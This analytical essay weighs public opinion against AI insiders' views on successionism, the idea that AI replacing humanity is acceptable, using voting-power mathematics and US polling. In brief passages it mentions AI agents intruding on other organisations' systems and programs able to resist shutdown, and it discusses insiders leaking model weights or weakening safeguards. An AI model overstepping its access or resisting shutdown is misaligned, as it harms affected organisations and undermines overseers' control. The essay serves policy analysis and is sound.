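# Does public acceptance of AI replacing humanity matter more than the views of AI insiders?

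## Successionism, insiders and the claim in dispute

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) used the word, "for lack of a better term", for people who expect machines to cause human extinction within their own lifetimes and accept that. The term is recent, but the roboticist Hans Moravec expressed the idea long ago when he called future machines humanity's "mind children". A recent Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of training machines by reward, as saying that losing humans "would be OK" if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

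Most arguments for the view start from the claims that conscious experience is what matters morally and that it does not need a human body. On this reasoning, if a machine could have richer experiences than a person, preferring the person is a prejudice. Some people hold the view for less philosophical reasons. Critch has met some who think humanity does not deserve to survive and others who see AI systems as humanity's children, and he suspects that romances with chatbots will win over more people.

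This dispute is more about power than philosophy. Some successionists work at the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. One argument is that the view is most dangerous among these people because they work directly on the systems. The counterargument is that everybody else's opinion matters more, because it shapes laws and elections and determines whether a government could stop a dangerous system. Before weighing the two arguments, it helps to distinguish several attitudes that are often all called successionism.

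### Views that resemble successionism

If a button would keep humans alive and in charge of their future without making anyone worse off, a successionist would see no strong reason to press it, and some would refuse. Sutton comes close to refusing when he asks whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing.

Supporters of *handover* want humans to survive but deliberately give AI lasting control over the direction of society. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes people in this future as comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation they no longer steer. She distinguishes handover from successionism, which she thinks is much rarer. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues openly for handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, and wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned,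 coherent and well tested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied in late November 2026 that he or the company favours handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that Amodei's own writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, suggest otherwise.

*Acquiescence* means putting up with AI replacing or ruling humans without believing that it is good. People who acquiesce would gladly stop it if they could, but they see no way to, so they carry on. Teslo met a man at a large AI lab who expects a benevolent machine to rule everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other, and he feared extinction more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, suspects that the industry's leaders are in roughly this position, and that most of them know people do not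 want a handover but have no better plan. If so, a company could bring about the future that handover advocates want even though nobody in the company wants it.

Critch's essay does not clearly separate successionism from acquiescence. His successionists include people who care only about their own goals and people so focused on the short term that they ignore what comes after. Many of them would presumably prevent AI from replacing humanity if doing so required no sacrifice, so under the narrower definition used here they acquiesce. His forecast that 1 to 10 percent of humans will "willfully tolerate" an economy that ends up without people is therefore mostly about tolerance, and it is weak evidence of how many will think the result good.

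Finally, a person may *predict* that AI will take over without endorsing it. Critch puts the chance that humanity fails to survive the arrival of advanced AI at around 85 percent, and he has built his career around lowering it. But prediction and endorsement do influence each other. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that people who build AI while fearing it feel an uncomfortable tension, which they can relieve by believing that replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Inevitability is the easiest of the three to accept because it requires no change of values. Kulveit offers this as an explanation of why the belief might spread, which leaves open whether it is true. He separately objects that replacement would be illegitimate, because most people want their children to inherit the future and so it would have to come by force or trickery.

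### A quarrel and a symposium

The best-known clash over successionism took place at a birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, between Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and his friend Larry Page, then chief executive of Google. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Page predicted humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted the vision was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

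Accounts differ on the details. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. The essay that Slashdot excerpts cites a 2017 conversation from the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and thought restraining it was wrong. That view is clearly successionist, while the one in the fireside version is less clearly so, since merging with machines might preserve something of humanity. These are other people's recollections of Page, and Musk had turned against him.

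Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Musk said that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. This high-minded origin story suited his case, since he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages on the ground that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable founding purpose. Metz and colleagues add a second motive, which was Musk's anger that Google had bought DeepMind, an AI lab he had invested in. Even allowing for these other motives, one insider's conviction changed the course of AI by alarming a rival into founding another lab.

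Convictions can also change. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacement. Teslo similarly interprets it to mean that Musk has accepted the possibility.

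In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an audience that included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI, along with people from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be its best carrier. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could just be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

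Carson's presence shows that attending the symposium proves little about a guest's beliefs, and the guests disagreed among themselves. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Vox concludes that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. The symposium supports the weaker claim that some people who work at frontier companies hold the view and will say so in friendly company if they are not named in print.

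Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks coverage of this kind misses most of the problem. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) points out that many technologists dislike the thought of alien machines displacing humans, yet hope that *posthumans* (radically enhanced people, or human minds running as software) will take over. They see posthumans as transformed versions of ourselves. Torres divides the programme into two steps, creating or becoming a new species and then letting it replace the old one. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view hopeless because ordinary humans in a posthuman world would use up resources while being useless to those in charge.

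The point about labels is sound, because a survey whose only question is whether AI should replace humans will miss a respondent who hopes to become software and expects everyone else to fade away. The prediction about coexistence is more contestable, since it depends on the assumption that posthumans would not keep anyone around they did not need. Even if the prediction is right, someone who wants coexistence and is wrong about where it leads has made a mistake, possibly a fatal one, but has not endorsed replacement. Torres nevertheless lists Amodei among the "pro-extinctionists" because of remarks about life extension and uploaded minds, while granting that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the human species should die out.

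### Who counts as an insider

An *insider* is a person whose job gives them access to a frontier AI system or authority over one. Examples include an engineer who can alter the training code and a security officer who guards the finished model. The *public* is everyone else, in their roles as voters, users, workers and protesters.

Some people are hard to classify as either insiders or members of the public. A chief executive may never touch the code but can order a release, and that authority makes them an insider. Investors vary in how much influence they have. Musk put money into DeepMind but had no say once Google bought it. When OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, large investors and employees threatening to quit pressed it to back down within five days. A shareholder with a board seat or an effective veto therefore belongs with the insiders,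 and one who merely owns stock belongs with the public. A regulator with the legal power to block a model has authority over it and is to that extent an insider. But that power comes from legislation, so when a regulator carries out what voters demanded, the influence is the public's.

Former employees count as members of the public, though unusually well-informed ones, because they lose their access when they leave. They can become insiders again, as about fifteen people who left OpenAI did by founding Anthropic in 2021. Fame in the field does not determine who is an insider. An eminent professor with no access to a frontier system is a member of the public here, and so is Faggella, which means that some of successionism's most prominent advocates are not insiders.

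### The case for worrying about insiders

The very few people who can build a frontier AI system have a large say in what it learns to value, which tests it must pass and when customers get it. A smaller number protect the model's *weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained system and let anyone who copies them run it. A voter who would welcome AI replacing humanity has no direct control over any of this, but an engineer with the same opinion might weaken a safeguard, keep quiet about a warning sign or smuggle the weights out. If the system were capable enough, the damage might be irreversible.

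The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, makes a version of this argument. According to the summary accompanying her June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, so few people have the technical ability that their personal beliefs become "load-bearing" for decisions affecting a whole civilisation. Sun recalls one man at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running things after AI surpassed them. She doubts that such views are common in the labs. She worries less about a lone saboteur than about a culture in which influential people cannot agree that humans should stay in control, which makes it harder to make progress on safety policy. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has a similar impression. The essay excerpted by Slashdot quotes him as saying that the believers are few but hold "stations of great influence".

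Much safety research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Critch argues that this doesn't protect against a developer who wants AI to replace humanity, because a perfectly obedient system would help. He adds that successionists with quite different motives can work together without comparing them.

The argument also doesn't depend on insiders being sincere believers, since those who shrug off human extinction have the same access to AI systems. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that only a few scientists and executives have called extinction an acceptable tradeoff, while many more regard it as bad but shrug it off.

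### The counterargument

The reply draws on several sources; the version here is assembled from them and is not the work of a single author. Critch comes nearest to its spirit. He expects the outcome to turn on how many humans tolerate an economy that no longer serves them, and his remedies are social movements that celebrate humanity, laws that require human involvement in industry, and businesses that serve people. All of them work on society at large. The part about access comes from security practice, where rules requiring two people to act together are long established. Put together, the argument runs:

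1. Public opinion shapes the law on AI, and the elections that choose who writes it.
2. Public opinion sets the political room for a *halt*, meaning an end to the training, use or spread of an AI system judged dangerous.
3. *Shared control*, a rule that a sensitive action needs approval from two or more people, shrinks the *leverage* of any one insider, that is, how much that person can change the chance of an outcome.

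Therefore what the public thinks about AI replacing humanity matters more than what insiders think.

"Matters more" is a comparison, so it needs a test of when a change in one group's view would change the outcome. The first two premises raise the importance of the public, while the third lowers the importance of insiders, but only of those acting alone.

The claim also assumes, without saying so, that public acceptance of replacement is common or could become so. Vox supposes that the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant, and Williams calls even handover extremely unpopular. If that hostility is permanent, public opinion is a lasting protection, and the remaining danger comes from whoever can get around it. The assumption looks more plausible if acquiescence counts as acceptance, because people can put up with much that they would never vote for. Replacement may not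 need majority acceptance, either. Critch forecasts that the tolerant minority will gain power as the economy changes because it is willing to go along.

The other assumption is that the public will have the time and legal means to act. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco expect AI systems to begin improving themselves within months, while the United States elects a Congress every two years. Even with enough time, people may lack the means. Sun contrasts today's office workers with twentieth-century factory workers, whose unions bargained over new machines and won wage rises tied to productivity. Most office workers have no union. They can protest against a data centre or boo a graduation speaker, and Sun thinks many people feel they have no other way to influence what happens.

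## What it means for a group to be decisive

We can find out whose views matter more by changing one group's view, holding everyone else's fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes. If it does, the group is *decisive* in that situation. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) similarly define a single voter's power as the chance that a side wins if the voter supports it, minus the chance that it wins if the voter opposes it, with every other vote unchanged.

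The test holds only people's views fixed, so their reactions still count. If an engineer leaks a model and an angry public forces it offline, that reaction is part of the outcome. But the test leaves out persuasion, which is a real limitation. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives the example of an observer who sits on a committee without a vote but is likely to convince the members. The observer never casts the deciding vote but may still settle the matter. Larry Page's remarks to Elon Musk had this kind of effect, because they influenced events through what someone else then chose to do.

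### When both groups pass the test, or neither does

The test can give more than one answer, or none. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) imagines that lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, removing either one prevents the fire. If the wood is dry and either is enough, removing only one does not prevent the fire. The two events are the same in both cases, and only the rule connecting them to the fire differs.

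Insiders and the public can take the place of the lightning and the match. Suppose each group either accepts or rejects AI replacing humanity. The table shows which group is decisive under each rule.

| Insiders | Public | If replacement needs both groups to accept | If either group's acceptance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | both | neither |
| accept | reject | the public | insiders |
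| reject | accept | insiders | the public |
| reject | reject | neither | both |

If some insiders accept replacement and most of the public would reject it, the world is roughly in the second row. Two people could agree on that and still disagree about which group is decisive, because one thinks replacement needs the public's tolerance and the other thinks a few insiders with access could bring it about. Much of the dispute is therefore about the rule, and even perfect polling would not settle that part. Halpern thinks arguments about causes belong here, in the choice of model, because we can't tell from a definition of causation which model fits the world better.

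Neither rule is realistic as it stands. Voters can't train a frontier model, so their acceptance could be enough only if they elected a government that found people to do it. Replacement would also take many steps. Some might need one person and others might need millions to go along, so a group that is decisive at one step could be irrelevant at another.

Cases where neither group is decisive are awkward because nobody seems responsible for the outcome. In Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would still have caused the damage, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could join. The shares always add up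 to the total, and each of the ten people gets a tenth of the blame.

That is a sensible way to share blame, but it is not much help in deciding whose mind to change. When insiders and the public both accept replacement, the Shapley value gives each group half the responsibility, whether replacement needed acceptance from both groups or only one. The result also depends on how one counts the parties. In one of Sempere's invented examples, a charity sends reminders for a government vaccination programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, and for about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. Anyone applying the measure to AI would first have to decide whether the public is one party or hundreds of millions.

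### Holding a view and being able to act on it

People arguing about successionism often fail to distinguish how many people hold the view, how many of them would act on it, what access they have, and whether anyone could undo what they did.

A poll mostly measures how many people hold a view. Insiders who hold successionist views but would never break a rule or weaken a safeguard add little danger, so the main concern is whether they would act on those views. The public may add to the danger just by acquiescing. The same poll result, say 10 percent acceptance, would therefore be evidence of different things in a laboratory and in a country.

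A formal say in a decision can give someone no power to change it. Gelman and his co-authors describe four voters who hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three largest can form a majority, so the voter with 2 votes can never change the result. A small shareholder in an AI company may be in that position, while a junior engineer with no vote may be able to copy the model's weights.

The other group has longer to respond if the act can be undone. A legislature can repeal a bad law, and a company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". The rabbits multiplied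 and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin had acted. If the release had been easy to reverse, his neighbours could have become decisive later.

### Acts that one person can complete

Austin's rabbits are an example of what Bostrom and colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise when each of several people can take a step alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the step's value separately and makes random errors. Even a harmful step goes ahead if one person overestimates its value enough. In one version of the model, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one does so is about half. Adding people makes the group's average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the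 most optimistic estimate more extreme, and the most optimistic member decides whether the step is taken.

The arithmetic is short. If each of n people has a chance p of acting, each refrains with chance 1 − p. All of them refrain with chance (1 − p)^n, provided they decide independently. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 1,000 people has an independent 0.1 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The 0.1 percent could mean that one person in twenty holds the view and one in fifty of those would act, or that one in five hundred holds it and half of those would act. Counting believers would make the first laboratory look far more dangerous, with 50 believers compared with 2, though the risk is the same in both.

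Independence is a strong assumption because colleagues share friends, managers and a workplace culture, so what tempts one may tempt others. If the average number of people who act stays the same, such correlation lowers the chance that anyone acts and raises the chance that several act together.

A successionist also differs from the well-meaning people in the model, who want the same thing but disagree about the facts. An engineer who would welcome the end of humanity may have the facts right but want something different. The arithmetic still holds, but the proposed remedy works less well. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by holding a vote among everyone able to act. Somebody who regards the majority's attachment to humanity as a prejudice has little reason to defer. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should get a vote, using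 a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour while almost all of the millions whom the act would affect are against. They leave the question open, but the case shows that a group can be decisive without having a right to decide.

Lone action can also be good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. The formula applies to whistleblowers as well as saboteurs. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a reckless plan, there is a 63 percent chance that someone will. This is only partly reassuring, because exposing a theft of weights does not recover them.

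Economists have a more general way to separate acts that need one person from acts that need many. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and illustrates it with city walls. Sometimes a city's safety depends on the total effort of everyone who works on the wall. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the *best shot*.

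Keeping weights secret is a weakest-link task, since one careless or disloyal person can undo everyone else's work. For people who want the weights out, it is a best-shot task, in which one success is enough. Varian finds that adding people makes weakest-link systems less reliable and systems that depend on total effort more reliable. A laboratory that doubles the number of people with access therefore takes on more risk, even if the newcomers are as trustworthy as the existing staff. Rules that require a second person's approval are meant to change the kind of task, so that no one can leak the weights alone.

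Public opposition is closer to total effort, because votes, protests and donations add up. Its weakness is different: free riding. In Varian's model, whoever gains most relative to the effort it takes them does all the work, and everyone else does nothing. Real people are less calculating, but a hundred million opponents of AI replacement may still produce little more pressure than a few committed campaigners.

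A single party can also defeat some public aims. Suppose a halt works only if 20 developers all comply, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying. If those chances are independent, the halt has only a 36 percent chance of succeeding. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the same curse, since any one party can block the plan, much as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution.

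### One voter and the whole electorate

An election shows how little power one person can have inside a group that decides everything. Suppose n other people vote by tossing fair coins. One more vote settles the result if they tie. With ten voters, 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations are ties, so the chance is about one in four. For large numbers it is close to

√(2/(πn)),

a result that goes back to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965. With a million voters, the chance is about 1 in 1,250.

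That is surprisingly high, but it falls sharply if opinion leans even slightly to one side. If each voter has a chance q of choosing one side, the formula is multiplied by [4q(1 − q)]^(n/2). At q = 50.5 percent and a million voters, the chance falls to about 1 in 6.5 trillion trillion. Ord reports in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that the philosopher Jason Brennan used the same lean for an electorate the size of America's in 2004 and got about 1 in 10^2,659.

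Both extremes come from assuming that the lean is known exactly. If support is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, the chance that a given voter among a million decides the outcome is about 1 in 200,000. Ord also derives a minimum that requires much less information. If the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak, the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least 2u/n, where u is the underdog's chance of winning and n is the number of voters. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, each of a million voters has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the outcome.

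Election data support the middle position. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi use American and European results to reject the square-root rule, and find that the chance of a vote being decisive is roughly proportional to 1/n. Gelman's earlier paper with Katz and Tuerlinckx counts about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century. None were tied, though about 500 came within 1,000 votes. Ord mentions a closer case in the Australian state of Victoria, where control of the upper house in 1985 came down to one vote in a single district.

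When one side is sure to win, the chance that a single vote among n decides the outcome is even lower than 1/n. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman notes that 15 to 20 million Californians would vote in the next presidential election and that the chance of a tie there was far below 1 in 20 million. A referendum on letting AI replace humanity would probably be just as lopsided, and no single voter would noticeably affect the result.

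The electorate would still decide the referendum. Halpern compares a candidate's 6–5 win, where any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides, with an 11–0 win, where no single supporter could. In the 11–0 case, five other supporters would have to switch before one person's vote could change the result, so Halpern gives each supporter a *degree of responsibility* of 1/6. In a 60–40 vote among a million people, no voter could reverse the result alone, but 100,001 members of the majority could do it by switching together.

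This is why comparing one insider with the whole public is misleading. An engineer who can release a model alone has far more leverage than one voter, but the electorate may have more than all the engineers together. People who worry about insiders tend to have individuals in mind, while people who put public opinion first think of the public as a whole, so each side can get the answer it prefers by choosing the unit. A fair comparison is between two individuals or two whole groups.

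Even then, partial changes of view work differently in the two groups. Among 1,000 insiders who each have a 0.1 percent chance of acting, halving that chance cuts the danger that at least one will act from 63 to 39 percent, and cutting it by nine-tenths leaves about 10 percent. Some danger remains unless the chance falls to zero. In the 60–40 electorate, persuading 50,000 people would not change who wins, but persuading 100,001 would. A campaign to change minds inside AI companies would therefore bring gradual gains, while one aimed at voters might seem useless until shortly before it succeeded.

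An individual voter can still be important. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, points out that a larger population lowers the chance that one vote decides an election but raises the number of people who benefit if the better side wins, and these effects roughly cancel out. When both candidates have a real chance, a vote can be well worth casting for its effect on the outcome. The argument is much weaker in a landslide, because the chance of deciding the election then falls much faster than the number of people who benefit rises as the population grows.

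### A willing engineer and a hostile staff

Suppose an engineer who would welcome AI replacing humanity works in a country where most people hate the idea. The engineer can copy and release a model's weights without help, and nobody else is willing to. The engineer is decisive about the release because changing the engineer's mind would prevent it, while a change in public opinion at that moment would make no difference.

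Replacement is a further step after the release. If the model could do nothing dangerous without months of work in data centres that the government can close, the hostile public would stop replacement, which could go ahead only if the public changed its view. The public is then decisive about replacement, even though it had no control over the release. If the model doesn't need that work, the public's hostility comes too late to prevent replacement.

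Who is decisive depends on the details of the story. If a second engineer were also willing to leak the weights, neither would be decisive alone, but the two together would be. If public hostility had already led to a law requiring a colleague to approve any copying of weights, the engineer might never have had the chance to leak them. Voters who seem powerless on the day of the leak could therefore have been decisive a year earlier, so the test has to specify a time as well as a group.

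Now suppose that the staff of every frontier company reject AI rule, but most voters want it and elect a government that promises a handover. The staff are decisive only if the government can't replace them, because then they can block the plan by refusing to build the system. Sempere describes a job with seven qualified and otherwise idle applicants, where no single applicant's counterfactual impact is more than zero because another would do the work. One engineer who resigns in protest is in the same position, so blocking the plan would require nearly everyone with the skills to refuse.

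Staff disapproval alone would not stop a handover, because staff who hate the plan but keep working are acquiescing, which has the same effect as support. Their power to stop it also shrinks over time. Building a frontier system takes a large team, so a widespread refusal could stop it, but a handful of people might be able to run a finished one. The government would then need only a few willing people.

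## How many people accept replacement, inside AI companies and outside

Both imagined cases assumed that we know what staff and voters want. In reality, pollsters have often asked Americans about AI but hardly ever about replacement itself. Most of what outsiders know about the views of company staff comes from private conversations.

### What Americans think of a future run by AI

Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success, which is close to asking directly whether they accept replacement. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) published the main results in November. "Superintelligent" here means far more capable than any human.

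| Position | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

These results are about AI ruling people, so they are more relevant to handover than to replacement. Someone who refuses to live under AI would presumably also refuse to die out and be replaced by it, so opposition to replacement is probably at least as high as opposition to AI rule.

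Only some of the 41 percent who did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI accepted it. On the question about a world without work, 20 percent welcomed the idea and 15 percent were unsure. If 15 percent were also unsure about living under a superintelligent AI, about 26 percent would be willing to. That is a guess, but it suggests that support for handover is a minority view, though not a tiny one. To show how unpopular a 20 percent position is, Teslo notes that 23 percent of Americans told another pollster they wanted the United States to take over Greenland. Still, 20 percent of American adults is some fifty million people.

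The button in this poll also differs from the one that helped to define successionism, which could be pushed without giving anything up. Pushing this one would stop AI from advancing, so people would lose any medicines and wealth that better AI might bring. Many of the 42 percent who did not say they would push it may simply want those things.

Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", because the questions described hopeful futures, not disasters. That assumes respondents believed the hopeful part. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. People with those worries may take "a world run by AI" to mean a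 world run by the people who own the AI. Part of the opposition would then be distrust of particular companies, and might soften if those companies earned more trust.

### How the question moves the answer

The largest recent polls on AI policy measure opinion about the speed of AI development, not about replacement. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

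| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Too fast, or slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% |
| The Economist and YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% |
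| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | 59% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% |

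The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 22-point gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which were conducted about a week apart. Quinnipiac's options gave a reason for slowing or stopping and made both temporary, while CBS's gave no reason or end date. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent chose to stop and 14 percent supported the current pace, compared with 12 and 37 percent in the CBS poll. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, so anyone who saw only that article would underestimate how many would accept a stop with a safety condition attached.

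The gap may reflect polling method as well as wording, because Quinnipiac telephones people and YouGov uses an online panel. Timing matters too, because Fox asked its question in January, months before AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

Four of the five polls give results by party, and in each, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. The gap was widest in the CBS poll, where 68 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans wanted to slow or stop AI development. In the other three, most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast.

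Questions about superintelligence produce a similar spread. In the Blue Rose poll, 45 percent wanted no superintelligent agents at all. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters oppose companies building such systems. According to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of voters support a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence. The proposal combines two policies, and its ban covers programs that can resist human attempts to shut them down, which are easier to oppose than all machines smarter than a person.

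Human control is more popular than any of these policies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is strong evidence against public support for handover, although respondents can call a goal important without giving anything up for it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a public that is fairly comfortable with AI having a role in decisions, "just not letting it make the final call". People evidently distinguish between AI that assists them and AI that rules them, even if a poll question blurs the two.

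### Middle options and careless answers

A pollster can shrink or enlarge a minority by offering or omitting a middle option. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited respondents at random. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 34 percent said more good while 55 percent said more harm. The questions differ, but AI probably did not lose three-quarters of its supporters in three months. Many people who lean towards AI when they have to choose will pick a neutral answer if a pollster offers one.

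In all five surveys, more respondents were negative than positive, and nearly all those with strong views were negative. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. The gap has also grown. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

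For a view as rare as successionism, careless answers are a more serious problem than neutral ones. Roser leaves out opt-in panels, which anybody can join, and gives an example of how misleading they can be. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed.

Careless answers can inflate poll support for a rare view. Suppose 2 percent of the public accept replacement, and 5 percent of respondents click yes or no at random. Half of the random clickers say yes, which adds 2.5 points. The other 95 percent answer honestly and add 1.9 points. The poll then shows 4.4 percent support, more than twice the true figure, and most of the yes answers come from people who clicked at random. The same carelessness would lower support for a view held by 70 percent only to 69 percent.

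Polls are therefore far more reliable for showing that most Americans dislike AI rule than for showing whether 1 percent or 5 percent would welcome replacement. Critch forecasts that between 1 and 10 percent would tolerate an economy without people, and a cheap online poll would be least trustworthy in that range.

Online samples can give misleading results even when they match the population's age and sex. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked the same questions about AI of a nationally representative sample and of users of Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but its answers still differed substantially from those of the representative sample. Blue Rose Research's results therefore deserve some caution, since it used web panels for an earlier survey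 of 6,265 people in December 2025 (Blue Rose Research, 2026). A better method is unlikely to overturn a large majority, but the rough figure of 26 percent for people willing to live under AI could easily be off by several percentage points.

### Sympathy for machines

Successionists usually argue that machines could deserve moral concern, so public concern for machines might seem like a step toward accepting replacement. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has tracked such attitudes since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

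Sympathy for AI was surprisingly common at first. In the Sentience Institute's figures from the 2021 survey, 37 percent of US adults agreed with "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", and 58 percent supported a global ban on developing sentience in machines. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected about 15 and 24 percent. Their underestimates of both sympathy and hostility suggest that people in communities interested in technology can misjudge public opinion on this subject. By 2023 support for legal rights was 38 percent, and one adult in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient.

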